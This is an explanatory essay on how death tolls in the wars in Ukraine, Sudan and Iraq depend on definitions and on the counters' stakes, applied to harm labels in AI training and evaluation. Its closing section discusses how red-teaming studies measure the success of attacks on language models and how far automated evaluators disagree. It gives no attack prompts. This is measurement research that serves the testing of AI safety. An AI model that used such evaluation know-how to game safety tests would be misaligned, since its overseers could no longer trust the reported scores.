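# Counting harm when the labelers have a stake in the number: lessons from casualty counts for AI training data and evaluations

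## What a harm count is and how it enters an AI system

On 21 September 2022, Russia's defense minister, Sergei Shoigu, announced that 5,937 Russian soldiers had died in the seven months since the invasion of Ukraine. The same day, Ukraine's General Staff put the number at 55,110. Meduza, an independent Russian news outlet, reported both figures in *Casualty data reported by Russian defense minister contradicts ministry’s previous reports* (2022).

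A harm count is the number of cases of some harm among a given group in a given period, whether the harm is a soldier's death or a chatbot's answer that helps a user commit a crime. Each count depends on at least one labeler, a person, organization or AI model that decides whether a case counts as harm. Many labelers have a stake in the total, because they gain or lose money, reputation, legal safety or support for a cause depending on whether it is high or low. Armies and governments have long had stakes in the number of war dead, and statisticians, epidemiologists and journalists have spent decades learning to count the dead despite those stakes. AI developers now face the same difficulty with labels from their own staff, paid annotators and other AI models.

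### From event to count

A harm count passes through several steps, and the number can change at each one. An event happens, somebody reports it, a labeler decides whether the report describes the relevant harm, somebody adds up the labels, and somebody uses the total.

Many deaths are missing from the data before any labeler sees it. Volunteers and journalists keep a list of Russian soldiers whose deaths in Ukraine they can confirm by name. Zoria (2026), in *The BBC has named 285,023 dead Russian soldiers*, compares that list with Russia's own death registry, which held up to 450,100 war dead according to the hackers who obtained it. The gap suggests how many deaths never reach an obituary, a memorial or a public grave. A warring party can widen such a gap by keeping reporters out, without falsifying any records.

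At the next step, the labeler has the report and decides what to do with it. Turse (2026) reports in *Pentagon Finally Counts an Iran War Death* that the US military took about six months to acknowledge the March 2026 death of Maj. Sorffly Davius in the Iran war, and did so after months of questions from a news outlet.

Adding up the records also takes judgment. Mediazona's *Leaked Rosstat data reveals 500,000 Russian war dead* (2026) describes how journalists cleaned two leaked databases of Russian deaths from all causes, one with 29.7 million records and the other with 15 million. Almost every death appeared in several versions, and the cleaned total was 11,658,178 deaths. For about 286,000 deaths, the registry had marked the last version as revoked. The journalists matched 23,000 of these to a replacement record and kept the other 263,000 as evidence of real deaths, though a stricter analyst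 could have dropped them.

The next stage is use, when the origin of a number is easily lost. On the day of the two Russian tolls, a British Foreign Office minister said on the radio that 55,000 Russian soldiers had died. Fact-checkers at Full Fact concluded that the figure seemed to come directly from the Ukrainian General Staff's daily update. When several counts exist, users can also choose which one to cite. The UK Home Office's *Security situation*, a country note on Sudan, gives fatality figures ranging from 20,000 to 150,000, so a user could cite either figure and still quote the note accurately.

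A harm count for an AI system goes through the same steps. A user has a conversation with a chatbot, and a complaint, an automatic filter or a random sample brings it to a labeler's attention. The labeler compares it with a written policy, and the company totals the labels and uses them. AI differs most from war in how the results are used. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers on data annotation, describes "ground truth" as the labels that developers assume to be correct when they train a model and again when they evaluate it. The same labels can also be used in a public report.

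Suppose a chatbot recommends a lethal dose of a common painkiller, and an annotator labels the conversation harmless. If the company trains its filter on that label, the filter learns to let such advice through. If the label is part of an evaluation's answer key, any filter that catches the advice loses points. The public report also counts one fewer harmful conversation for that month. None of these uses exposes the mistake, because a filter trained on wrong labels will score well against the same wrong labels. A false label can mislead readers as a false death toll does, but it can also change how the system handles later conversations.

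### The basic measures

Suppose a chatbot holds 1,000,000 conversations a month, and 2,000 of them are truly harmful. In practice nobody would know how many are harmful, but this example assumes a number so that a labeler's errors can be measured. A labeler reviews every conversation, catches 1,600 of the harmful ones and wrongly marks 9,980 of the harmless ones as harmful.

| Measure | Definition | In the example |
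|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | Share of all cases, or of all views, that are harmful | 2,000 of 1,000,000 = 0.2% |
| Sensitivity | Share of truly harmful cases that the labeler marks as harmful | 1,600 of 2,000 = 80% |
| False positive rate | Share of harmless cases that the labeler marks as harmful | 9,980 of 998,000 = 1% |

The labeler's count is 1,600 + 9,980 = 11,580, nearly six times the truth. In general:

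count = (sensitivity × harmful cases) + (false positive rate × harmless cases)

When harm is rare, false positives tend to far outnumber true positives in the count. Raising this labeler's sensitivity from 80% to 100% would add 400 cases, while raising its false positive rate from 1% to 2% would add 9,980. A check on whether a count of a rare harm is too high should therefore start with how often harmless cases are labeled harmful.

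A correct total is also weaker evidence of good labels than it looks. If 2,000 of 1,000,000 conversations are harmful, a labeler with a sensitivity of 50% and a false positive rate of 0.1% would mark 1,000 harmful conversations and 998 harmless ones. Its total of 1,998 is almost exactly right and would be accurate enough for a public report. But the labeler missed half the harmful conversations, and about half of those it marked are harmless, so its labels would make poor training data and an even worse answer key for evaluation.

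### Four ways of counting war dead

Official registration counts deaths from the state's ordinary records. In November 2026 two hacker groups gave journalists files from Rosstat, Russia's statistics agency, and Mediazona found at least 490,000 dead soldiers registered by the end of September. Hancock (2026) notes in *Official Russian Data Shows 450,000 Killed in War, Death Rate Accelerating* that Russia has disclosed no battlefield losses since September 2022. Meduza explains in *More than 700,000 Russian troops died in the war in Ukraine* (2026) that the registry is still a partial count because it omits soldiers whose deaths nobody has registered yet, and that the share of late registrations has grown sharply since 2024. With missing soldiers included, the estimate rises above 700,000. Russia's registry kept working, but in most wars registration breaks down, according to Obermeyer, Murray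 and Gakidou (2008) in *Fifty years of violent war deaths from Vietnam to Bosnia*.

Incident recording means compiling a list of individual deaths from reports and documents. Mediazona's *Russian losses in the war with Ukraine* (2026) presents a list of names that the outlet keeps with the BBC's Russian service and volunteers, who search relatives' social media posts, local news and statements by regional authorities. The list held 248,800 names on 11 September 2026, about half the number of soldiers in the registry at the end of that month. In the table's terms, a careful list has a very low false positive rate but modest sensitivity. It is hard to dismiss as a minimum because outsiders can check each entry, but its total depends on what people were willing and able to make public.

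Household surveys ask a sample of people about deaths in their families and scale up the answers. Obermeyer and colleagues used surveys from 2002 and 2003 in which one person per household reported on brothers and sisters. They calculated the fraction of deaths caused by war injuries and applied it to United Nations estimates of all deaths. Families that had lost many members were less likely to be sampled, so the researchers weighted each family by its original number of siblings divided by the number still alive. For 13 countries between 1955 and 2002, they estimated 5.4 million violent war deaths, on average three times the figure in a database built from media and eyewitness reports. The estimate is uncertain because the surveys recorded only 917 war deaths, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 3.0 to 8.7 million. Surveys also miss families with no survivors. Critics of wartime surveys,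 especially the surveys behind the disputed Iraq tolls, have also suspected respondents of inventing deaths for political reasons.

Multiple systems estimation, also called capture-recapture, uses the overlap between several incomplete lists to estimate how many cases all of them missed. The less the lists overlap, the more deaths they have probably missed. Dahab, in *War time mortality in Sudan*, describes three lists drawn from a public survey on social media, a survey passed through private networks, and obituaries posted online. The research team matched names within and across the lists and estimated that 61,000 people died from all causes in Khartoum state in the war's first 14 months, including over 26,000 from violence. The conflict monitor ACLED acknowledges that the estimate of violent deaths alone exceeds its own count for the whole of Sudan over that period. The method's main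 weakness is dependence between sources. If the relatives who post obituaries also answer the surveys, the lists will overlap heavily and the estimate of missing deaths will be too low.

According to Asher's *Developing a Science for Recording, Estimating Casualties*, a conference of 30 specialists concluded that no single method is best and that the field needs a toolbox of methods. That seems right. The methods fail for different reasons, so a labeler who can distort one may be unable to distort another.

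### Why counts disagree

Two counts of the same harm can differ because the labelers define it differently, or because someone made an honest mistake or had a stake in the number. Each cause calls for a different remedy, and a critic who assumes bad faith will often be wrong.

Sudan's toll for 2025 shows how much a death count can depend on definitions. ACLED recorded about 19,000 deaths from political violence, while the Uppsala Conflict Data Program, a Swedish research team, recorded more than 70,000. allAfrica's *Sudan's Death Toll in 2025 Could Be As High As 100,000* (2026), an analysis by the conflict researcher Paola Vesco and four colleagues, traces much of the difference to source choice and recording rules. When its sources disagree, ACLED takes the most conservative figure. It counts only deaths that it can link to a specific incident, although it sometimes spreads a credible overall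 toll across incidents it already has on file. Uppsala also accepts totals for a longer period or a wider area. This made a very large difference in the city of El-Fasher, where Uppsala adopted a Yale University estimate of 60,000 killed. Another main reason ACLED gives for its low figures is that higher totals include deaths from hunger and lack of health care. This is true of some totals, but it cannot explain the gap with Uppsala, whose figure also covers only direct deaths.

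Counts would contain honest errors even if no labeler cared about the total. Russian registry records sometimes lacked the day of death, and Rosstat filled the gap with the first of the month or the date of registration. Such errors may partly cancel out, but others all push the count in the same direction. Obermeyer and colleagues point out that eyewitnesses are least likely to go where the killing is worst, so media counts run low even when everyone is honest. A consistent error in one direction is therefore not, by itself, evidence that the counters had a stake in the total. Honest counters can publish a range. Vesco's team surveyed Uppsala's expert coders and used the answers to build a model that converts any single reported toll into a range of plausible ones.

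When labelers have a stake in the count, the error follows a different pattern and tends to favor their interest. Shoigu's figure was 5,937, though journalists had already confirmed more than 6,600 dead soldiers by name that day. The Ukrainian figure of 55,110 looks far too high. The Los Angeles Times' *How many Russians have died in Ukraine* (2023) reports that Russian records showed 25,000 more inheritance cases than expected for men aged 15 to 49 in all of 2022. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Researchers put Russian death toll in Ukraine at over 160,000* (2025) gives a later estimate of about 20,000 soldiers killed that year. Late registrations may still raise these numbers, but hardly enough to double them. Meduza and Mediazona, which produced both estimates, are critical of the Kremlin, so any stake they had would probably have made the estimates higher.

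The same governments erred in the opposite direction when they counted the other side's dead. In September 2022 Russia's defense ministry claimed 61,207 Ukrainian dead; that December a Ukrainian presidential aide put the number at 10,000 to 13,000. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Inglorious losses* (2022) gives both figures and notes that warring sides often play down their own losses and exaggerate the enemy's. Poor information alone would not produce a pattern of errors that favors the side doing the counting. A stake in the number need not affect every step of the count. The Russian state said nothing publicly about its losses for four years, while its registry offices kept recording the deaths.

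AI labelers also have reasons to prefer a low or high count. The company that runs the chatbot would like a low count of harmful conversations. A firm that sells filtering software, or a campaigner who wants the chatbot withdrawn, would like a high one. Paid annotators may favor whatever count their client appears to want. Munir and colleagues found that workers in insecure jobs put compliance ahead of their honest view to avoid losing pay. Suppose one labeler marks doubtful cases as harmless, with a sensitivity of 50% and a false positive rate of 0.05%, and another marks them as harmful, with a sensitivity of 95% and a false positive rate of 2%. For the same million conversations, the first reports 1,499 harmful cases and the second reports 21,860.

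### Where the comparison fails

A death is a fact whether or not anyone records it. *Accounting for Civilian Casualties*, by Jewell, Spagat and Jewell, begins with a US air strike that hit a wedding party at Deh Bala, Afghanistan, in July 2008 and killed 47 civilians, including both brides. People can argue over who was a civilian, or whether a war caused a death from disease, but they are arguing about how to classify a death that happened.

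Whether a text is harmful can be partly a matter of values. Annotators are more likely to flag hate speech when it targets their own racial group, according to research cited in a review by Munir and colleagues. They may notice what others overlook or have a different view of what is tolerable, and rereading the text may not settle which. The review argues that statistical methods that treat such disagreement as noise mistake differing views for error. This is a fair objection to using a single answer key for insults or political speech, but it is much weaker when harm depends on a fact, such as whether a chatbot's recipe for a poison would work. Labelers with a stake in the count can also use the objection as an excuse, because a self-serving label can pass for a difference in values.

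The chatbot example therefore has 2,000 harmful conversations under one written rule, applied as intended. A different rule would give a different number, and both numbers could be correct.

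## Fixing what counts as a death: the rival tolls of the Iraq war

Two published tolls of the Iraq war cover the same 40 months, from the US-led invasion in March 2003 to June 2006. The lower toll, 47,668, covers civilians who died by violence. The higher one, 654,965, covers deaths from any cause, among civilians and combatants alike, beyond the number expected without the war. Simple arithmetic shows that most of the gap does not come from these different definitions, although definitions do explain most of the gap between some other pairs of Iraq tolls.

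The lower figure comes from Iraq Body Count, a volunteer-run group that has compiled civilian deaths from news reports since the invasion. The other well-known tolls come from household surveys. Researchers from Johns Hopkins University and Al Mustansiriya University in Baghdad published two of them in the medical journal *The Lancet*, in 2004 and 2006. The second, *Mortality after the 2003 invasion of Iraq* (Burnham, Lafta and colleagues, 2006), gave the figure of 654,965. *Violence-Related Mortality in Iraq from 2002 to 2006* (Alkhuzai, Ahmad and colleagues, 2008) reported the results of the much larger Iraq Family Health Survey, which Iraqi ministries and the World Health Organization ran. The latest survey is *Mortality in Iraq Associated with the 2003–2011 War and Occupation* (Hagopian, Flaxman and colleagues, 2013), published in *PLOS Medicine*. Gilbert Burnham, who led the 2006 survey,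 was one of its twelve authors.

| Count | Period | What counts | Method and sample | Total | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq Body Count | March 2003 to June 2006 | Violent deaths of civilians | News, morgue and official reports; no sample | 47,668 | None |
| 2004 *Lancet* survey | March 2003 to September 2004 | Excess deaths, outside Falluja | 983 households in 33 clusters | 98,000 | 8,000 to 194,000 |
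| Burnham and colleagues, 2006 | March 2003 to June 2006 | Excess deaths | 1,849 households in 47 clusters | 654,965, of which 601,027 violent | 392,979 to 942,636; for violent deaths 426,369 to 793,663 |
| Alkhuzai and colleagues, 2008 | March 2003 to June 2006 | Violent deaths | 9,345 households in 971 clusters | 151,000 | 104,000 to 223,000 |
| Hagopian and colleagues, 2013 | March 2003 to June 2011 | Excess deaths | 1,960 households in 98 clusters | 405,000, or 461,000 with emigrants | 48,000 to 751,000 for 405,000; none for 461,000 |

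All four surveys include combatants, because interviewers did not try to separate them from civilians. Burnham and colleagues thought that families would hide a dead fighter's role and that asking about it could endanger the interviewers.

### How a few hundred deaths become a national total

In a cluster survey, researchers pick places at random, giving populous places a better chance of being picked. In each place they choose a starting household, and interviewers visit it and its neighbors. They ask who lives there, who has died since a given date, and how they died. The researchers turn the answers into a death rate and multiply it by the country's population.

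For example, interviewers for the 2006 survey heard of 300 violent deaths after the invasion. The sample held 12,801 people at the time of the interviews and somewhat fewer earlier, so 12,500 is a reasonable average. Over 40 months, that makes about 41,700 person-years.

300 deaths ÷ 41,700 person-years = 7.2 violent deaths per 1,000 people per year

The provinces in the sample had 26,112,352 inhabitants, which is the national figure minus two provinces that the teams failed to visit.

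0.0072 × 26,112,352 people × 3.33 years ≈ 627,000 violent deaths

The published figure of 601,027 is slightly lower; it comes from a statistical model that treats three stages of the war separately. With either figure, each violent death in the sample represents about 2,000 in the country.

Small mistakes in the data therefore become large ones in the national estimate. Spagat (2024) points out in *The violent death toll from the Iraq War* that one cluster in the 2006 data lists 24 violent deaths in July 2006, a month after the period was supposed to end. Removing those deaths would lower the estimated national toll by about 50,000.

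Clusters also make the total less certain than the number of interviews suggests. Forty neighboring households may all have lost people to the same bomb, so they provide less information than forty households scattered across the country. In the 2004 survey, the extreme case, 52 of the 73 violent deaths recorded after the invasion came from a single cluster in Falluja, a city that had seen heavy fighting. The researchers left Falluja out of their headline figure. Spagat used the survey's data, including Falluja, to estimate 260,000 violent deaths, with an interval from 65,000 to 640,000.

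A narrow confidence interval doesn't guarantee an accurate estimate either, because it reflects only random sampling error. If a team's way of choosing streets leads it to the worst-hit ones, more interviews will only narrow the interval around the same overestimate.

Researchers also have to decide how to account for places they could not reach and deaths that families did not report. The Family Health Survey's interviewers could not safely visit 115 of their 1,086 clusters, mostly in Anbar and Baghdad. Alkhuzai and colleagues filled the gap using Iraq Body Count's data on where people were dying, and assumed that the missing Baghdad clusters were four times as deadly as the ones they had visited. This raised the violent death rate from 0.80 to 1.09 per 1,000 people per year. They then assumed that families had failed to report 35% of deaths, which raised it to 1.67. Slightly more than half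 of the 151,000 estimated deaths therefore come from adjustments. Spagat accepts that some correction for the missing clusters was needed but finds the argument for the second adjustment weak. Without either adjustment, he puts the toll at 73,000. That is probably too low, since it treats the most dangerous clusters as if they were average, so it is best reported alongside the 151,000.

### How Iraq Body Count matches reports

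Iraq Body Count records individual incidents and does not estimate a total. Sloboda, Dardagan and colleagues describe the procedure in *Iraq Body Count*. Its staff search more than 200 news outlets and add records from hospitals, morgues, aid groups and officials. An incident needs at least a date, a place and a number of civilian dead, and three members of the group check each entry before publication.

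The group needs many sources because none is close to complete. Between January 2006 and September 2008, no single outlet covered more than 43% of the incidents in the database. But several sources often report the same bombing. Suppose one agency reports in the morning that a market bombing killed six people, and that evening a hospital doctor tells another agency that eight have died. The date and place match, so the group records one incident. If one source was clearly better placed to know the toll, the group uses that source's figure. If both are equally credible, it records a minimum of six and a maximum of eight.

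Morgue figures are harder to use because they are often only monthly totals. Suppose the Baghdad morgue received 900 victims of violence in a month for which the group had already recorded 500 deaths in the city. The group would add only the remaining 400. When a total lacks the detail needed for this subtraction, the group leaves it out. This method errs toward a low count. If relatives buried some of the 500 without going through the morgue, the group subtracts too many deaths.

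The group also needs a rule for who is a civilian. The group counts all noncombatants, all children, most women, and police in ordinary roles such as traffic duty as civilians. When reports leave a victim's status in doubt, which will mostly happen with adult men, it publishes a range that covers both possibilities.

### Violent deaths and excess deaths

A count of violent deaths requires somebody to judge how each person died. A count of excess deaths avoids that judgment but needs a baseline, an estimate of how many people would have died anyway:

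excess deaths = (wartime death rate − prewar death rate) × population × years

Hagopian and colleagues found a wartime rate of 4.55 deaths per 1,000 people per year and a prewar rate of 2.89. They calculated their toll of 405,000 from the difference, 1.66, but both rates are uncertain. The interval for the prewar rate alone runs from 1.56 to 4.04. If the prewar rate were 4.04 and everything else stayed the same, the toll would fall to about 125,000. This is why the interval for their toll is so wide, even though they interviewed more households than the 2006 team, Burnham and colleagues. The 2006 team had found a prewar rate of 5.5, almost twice as high, though their baseline began in January 2002, a year later than Hagopian and colleagues' baseline.

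Memory can distort the baseline too. People are more likely to forget or leave out an older death than a recent one, and each missing prewar death makes the war look deadlier. In the Family Health Survey, the rate of death from nonviolent causes rose from 3.07 to 4.92 after the invasion. Alkhuzai and colleagues suspected that faulty recall explained part of the rise, and they published a national toll only for violent deaths.

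Whether to count violent deaths or excess deaths depends on the question. Finding out who killed whom requires a count of violent deaths, but that count leaves out other victims of the war, such as a patient who dies because the hospital has lost power. To estimate how many Iraqis died because of the invasion, researchers need excess deaths, even though that number is much less certain.

### Splitting the gap

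The easiest difference to correct for is the period each toll covers. The 2004 *Lancet* survey estimated 98,000 excess deaths and the 2006 survey estimated 654,965, but the 2006 survey covers almost two more years, which were much deadlier. For the months that the 2004 survey covered, the 2006 data give 112,000 excess deaths.

The same precaution matters when comparing a survey with a running total. Iraq Body Count's *PLOS study compared to IBC and others* (2015) gives the group's count as 206,000 in April 2015, including combatants but not coalition troops. Only about 162,000 of those deaths occurred in the years the 2013 survey covered.

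With the periods matched, the remaining gap can be split into steps. The first column of figures below goes from Iraq Body Count's civilian total to the 2013 survey's highest figure, using the group's own numbers. The second goes from the same civilian total to the 2006 survey's total, using Spagat's figure of 77,000 for Iraq Body Count's total once combatants are included.

| Step | To the 2013 survey (2003–2011) | To the 2006 survey (2003–mid-2006) |
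|---|---|---|
| Iraq Body Count, civilians killed by violence | 119,000 | 48,000 |
| Add combatants | +43,000 | +29,000 |
| Left over: difference in method | +58,000 | +524,000 |
| Add nonviolent excess deaths | +185,000 | +54,000 |
| Add deaths in families that emigrated | +56,000 | not estimated |
| Survey total | 461,000 | 655,000 |

Definitions account for two thirds of the gap in the comparison with the 2013 survey (228,000 of 342,000 deaths), but only about 14% in the comparison with the 2006 survey (83,000 of 607,000). Even the 14% is slightly too high, because the 29,000 includes some civilian deaths that Iraq Body Count added to its records later. No choice of definition will reconcile the second pair of counts, so at least one of the two must be badly wrong about how many people died by violence.

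Iraq Body Count has an interest in making its leftover look small, so its figure of 58,000 needs checking. It depends on an estimate of 220,000 violent deaths, which the group calculated by reweighting the survey's published data. The survey paper attributed more than 60% of the excess deaths to violence, which implies about 245,000 violent deaths and a leftover of 83,000. Spagat's estimate from the same data is 200,000, which would make the leftover smaller, but the conclusion holds under all three estimates.

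The 56,000 deaths added for emigrants are by far the weakest part of the estimate. Hagopian and colleagues assumed that two million Iraqis had left, divided them into households of 5.34 people, and applied a finding from Syria that 14.9% of Iraqi refugee households had lost someone. They counted one death for each of those households and gave no interval for the new total.

### The case against the 2006 survey

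Much of the criticism concerns the choice of streets. In each area, the interviewers picked a main street at random, then a residential street that crossed it, then a starting house. Critics argued that main streets attract car bombs, patrols and gunfights, so homes just off them are more dangerous than homes deeper in a neighborhood. Burnham and colleagues had used satellite positioning to choose houses in 2004, but dropped it because soldiers or militiamen might mistake the device for a bomb trigger or a means of guiding air strikes. They conceded in the paper that interviewers might drift toward badly hit houses, though they saw no evidence of it.

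The 2013 team later plotted the 2006 survey's Baghdad clusters on a map of civilian deaths from leaked US military records and saw no particular pattern. But a map of the whole city cannot show whether one street was more dangerous than the next. The team, which included Burnham, also suggested that its own, more careful sampling may have avoided biases that overrepresented deaths in the two earlier *Lancet* surveys.

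Street choice probably explains only part of the excess. If the true toll was about 150,000, the sampled streets would have had to be four times as deadly as the country as a whole. The survey also placed only 26% of violent deaths in Baghdad, compared with 54% in the Family Health Survey and 60% in Iraq Body Count's records. Its estimate of violent deaths rose fourfold, from 231 a day in the first stage of the war to 925 a day in the year to June 2006. Over the same stages, Iraq Body Count's daily figure for civilians rose by about a quarter, and the Family Health Survey's barely changed. Alkhuzai and colleagues calculated that their Family Health Survey would have had to miss 87% of violent deaths to be compatible with 925 a day.

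Death certificates are the best evidence against the suspicion that families invented deaths. Interviewers asked for a certificate in 545 cases and saw one in 501. If families across Iraq held certificates at that rate, officials had issued roughly 550,000 of them for violent deaths. But *Iraq War mortality estimates*, a systematic review of the counts, records that Iraq's health minister put violent deaths at 100,000 to 150,000 in November 2006, based on hospital and morgue reports. Hagopian and colleagues suggest that officials kept issuing certificates during the war but the system for adding them up suffered, though the damage would have had to be severe to explain so large a gap.

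In February 2009 the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), a professional body for pollsters, censured Burnham after an eight-month inquiry. *Professor under ethical investigation* (Fishbein, 2009) reports that AAPOR had formally requested basic facts about the survey several times and received partial answers to a couple of its requests. A spokesman for Burnham's school at Johns Hopkins replied that the school was not a member of AAPOR and did not know how the inquiry had reached its conclusions. AAPOR's president said the censure was not a judgment on the survey's validity, because the information needed to assess that was missing.

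Later that month the school disciplined Burnham over a different matter. The paper had said that interviewers would collect nothing that identified respondents, but many forms contained names. Daily Research News Online's *Iraqi Death Toll Researcher Barred* (2009) reports that the school barred Burnham from leading research on human subjects for five years but stood by the survey's results. Spagat cites evidence that some of the data were fabricated and says Johns Hopkins never investigated it.

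Neither the censure nor the ban shows that 601,027 is too high. The case against the number rests on the other surveys, since even a well-documented survey can sample the wrong streets. But the missing documents leave no way to defend the number. When a result is five or ten times larger than others for the same period, readers need to see how the interviewers worked, and nobody outside the team can fully see that for this survey.

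### Do news-based counts miss most deaths?

Burnham and colleagues had expected their figure to be far above Iraq Body Count's. They wrote that, apart from Bosnia, they could find no conflict in which counts from reports had captured more than 20% of the deaths that surveys found. They also cited research on Guatemala, where newspapers reported over half of political killings in quiet years and less than 5% in the worst ones.

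Hagopian and colleagues made the argument more specific by citing a comparison in which Iraq Body Count had captured fewer than one in four of the deaths in the leaked US records. One of them had asked a *New York Times* reporter why the murder of a medical school dean in Baghdad had gone unreported, and the reporter replied that there were too many assassinations each day to cover them all.

Iraq Body Count drew a different conclusion from the same leak. Sloboda and colleagues analyzed a sample of the records and estimated that they might contain 15,000 civilian deaths new to the database, a large number but far less than three quarters of the total. Part of the disagreement may come from how deaths were matched. Iraq Body Count records some victims only as part of a monthly morgue total, with no incident attached, so a researcher comparing the two sources incident by incident would not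 find those victims and would count their deaths as missed.

The group's main reply is a like-for-like comparison with the 2013 survey. The survey's household interviews gave an estimate of 220,000 violent deaths, which implies that Iraq Body Count missed about 60,000, but the interval runs from 140,000 to 340,000, so it may have missed none. Adults' answers about their brothers and sisters gave a second estimate of 132,000 violent deaths among people aged 15 to 60. Iraq Body Count's 162,000 covers all ages, and the group reckons that excluding children and the elderly would lower it by at most about 20,000. The adjusted count would then be as high as the survey's second estimate or slightly higher.

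The general objection is sound, but it is not enough to support the 2006 toll. News reports surely missed many deaths in Iraq. The other available surveys suggest that news reports missed between very few and half of the deaths, but for the 2006 toll to be right, they must have missed around nine in ten.

### Spagat's reappraisal

Spagat's 2024 paper compares six surveys and Iraq Body Count, including combatants and using the same population figures wherever the data allowed. Besides the four surveys above, it covers the Iraq Living Conditions Survey, which reached 21,668 households in 2004, and a 2007 poll by the company ORB that estimated about a million violent deaths.

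He concludes that the sources fall into two groups. For the period to mid-2006, Iraq Body Count, the Family Health Survey and the 2013 survey give between 62,000 and 150,000 violent deaths, depending on the adjustments and the proof of death required. The Living Conditions Survey, which covers only the first 14 months or so, fits the same pattern. The 2006 *Lancet* survey gives 670,000 by his calculation. He discards it, along with the 2004 *Lancet* survey, whose clusters lay along a few main roads, and the ORB poll, whose answers contradicted those in two other polls by the same company. If forced to name one figure for any period, he would choose Iraq Body Count's with combatants added. For the war's first 20 years that is about 300,000; the paper originally printed 200,000, which Spagat's *Correction* (2024) fixed. He thinks the true number could be somewhat lower or, at a stretch, twice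 as high.

Discarding the surveys with strange results guarantees that the remaining ones agree, so the argument depends on finding faults in the discarded surveys that the others do not share. Spagat does find such faults, although the sources he keeps also have problems, including clusters that interviewers never reached and data that nobody has released. Those sources are also partly dependent, since the Family Health Survey's adjusted figure draws on Iraq Body Count. Its unadjusted figure of 73,000 does not, however, and is close to Iraq Body Count's 77,000.

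The 2013 survey is the strongest evidence because its sampling was better than that of the *Lancet* surveys and its data are public, so a skeptic can redo the calculation. Those data yield about 110,000 violent deaths for the period the 2006 survey covered.

### Who had a stake in which number

The US, British and Iraqi governments had an obvious stake in a low toll. The Wilson Quarterly's *How Many Dead?* notes that the 2006 survey appeared a few weeks before US congressional elections, that George W. Bush and Tony Blair both rejected it, and that the US and Iraqi governments were citing about 30,000 deaths at the time. Pacific Standard's *Counting the Dead Freighted with Controversy, Part 2* quotes a letter to *The Lancet* whose writer observed that policymakers had applauded studies with identical methods elsewhere. The governments' objection was self-interested, but the survey's estimate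 was still very likely several times too high.

Burnham and colleagues had their reputations at stake, and they presented the war as a catastrophe that needed outside scrutiny. They had also asked in 2004 for an independent body to check their findings, which would be odd if they knew their numbers were false.

Iraq Body Count is the most instructive case. Its founders' immediate aim was to end the violence in Iraq, which gave them a reason to want a high count, yet critics accuse it of counting far too low. The group has since acquired another stake, in the reputation of news-based counting. Spagat shares that stake because he co-wrote the chapter on the group's methods with its founders, and also co-wrote *Violent Deaths of Iraqi Civilians, 2003–2008* (Hicks, Dardagan and colleagues, 2011).

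A government that preferred low figures helped produce the Family Health Survey. Even so, the survey's adjustments raised its estimate, and its published toll is three times Iraq Body Count's.

If readers know a counter's stake, they know which way to expect an error and where to look for it. They still don't know whether the error exists, and in Iraq they would often have expected it in the wrong direction. Excluding everyone with a stake wouldn't help either, because few other people will spend years counting the dead in a war zone. Results that go against the counter's interest are more useful. Burnham had good reason to want the 2013 survey to confirm the 2006 one, but its results on violent deaths undercut the earlier survey.

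### What to publish before the count begins

AAPOR expects researchers to disclose the wording of their questions, the population they studied, how they drew the sample and how precise the results are. They can do so when the results come out. For choices about the definition that is too late, because anyone who has seen the total can use them to steer it. The 2004 team decided to leave out Falluja after seeing how many people had died there. The decision lowered the toll and was probably sensible, but readers have no way of knowing whether the team would have dropped an unusually peaceful cluster too. A count should therefore settle the following in writing before the first case comes in:

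- Whose deaths count, and how to treat a victim of unknown status. A rule that made every unidentified man a combatant would be simple to apply and would greatly reduce the civilian toll.
- Which causes count. If only violence does, the rule must cover ordinary crime as well, since Burnham and colleagues could not tell criminal murders from attacks on coalition forces.
- For excess deaths, which prewar months supply the baseline, and what to do if another source gives a different rate.
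- The first and last dates, the area, and what happens to cases that fall outside them.
- Whose losses a respondent should report. In southern Iraq, the share of people telling ORB's interviewers about a violent death fell by a factor of five when the question changed from the family to the household.
- What proof a labeler needs. In the 2013 survey, requiring a death certificate cuts the number of violent deaths to mid-2006 from 110,000 to 62,000.
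- Which population figure will scale up the sample, and which corrections for missing places or people are allowed, with a promise to publish the total both with and without them.

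## Fixing what counts as harmful output in AI tests

Developers and researchers test an AI model's safety by sending it requests that it should refuse or handle carefully, and counting how often it responds harmfully. When testers try to defeat the model's safeguards, they call this red teaming. They usually report the results as an attack success rate, the share of attempts that an evaluator marks as having drawn harmful output from the model. Like a death toll, this rate depends on a rule for what counts, though readers tend to take it as a fact about the model. Few researchers write that rule themselves.

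### How a test produces a score

In a test, the model answers a list of prompts and an evaluator labels the answers. The evaluator can be a person but is usually software. The simplest kind searches for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and labels any response without them as harmful. Other tests use a classifier trained to recognize unsafe text, or an AI judge, which is a language model that labels or scores a model's output. Some evaluators give a yes-or-no label. Others give a score, perhaps from 1 to 5, and the tester chooses the cutoff for counting a response as harmful.

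attack success rate = attempts marked as successful ÷ all attempts

Testers pick prompts that are likely to cause trouble, so an attack success rate does not measure how common harmful output is in ordinary use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, warns that error rates on its hardest test conversations do not represent ordinary traffic. An attack success rate is mainly useful for comparing two models, two attacks, or one model before and after a fix, and these comparisons only work if the definition of success stays the same.

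### Where the definitions come from

In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers from the main conferences on AI, language processing and human-computer interaction. Of these, 66 reported an attack success rate, but only five developed their own definition of harm. Another 23 adopted a definition from earlier work, 18 left the definition to an existing model, and 23 gave none. Some papers combined approaches, and others relied on rating scales, safety classifiers or human annotators.

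Borrowing a definition is often sensible, since it lets researchers compare their results with earlier ones. But the definition may be built into an evaluator that its new users never examined closely. One AI judge in the review receives only the model's response, without the request, and rates its "destructiveness or degree of harm" from 1 to 5. Another receives both, along with written rules, including one that excludes vague or very short responses. Researchers can report either judge's output as an attack success rate.

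### Eight evaluators, one set of responses

Wan and colleagues tested how much the choice of evaluator matters. They ran the same attack on two Meta models, Llama 2 and Llama 3, using 520 harmful requests from AdvBench, a widely used list. They then gave the 1,040 responses to eight evaluators of the kinds they had found in the review. The first author also labeled every response by hand under a written rule and marked 48 as harmful, 22 from Llama 2 and 26 from Llama 3.

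| Evaluator | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Missed, of 48 harmful | Wrongly marked, of 992 harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotator | 4.2% | 5.0% | n/a | n/a |
| Search for refusal phrases | 6.7% | 6.3% | 7 | 27 |
| Llama Guard 3 classifier | 6.7% | 5.8% | 3 | 20 |
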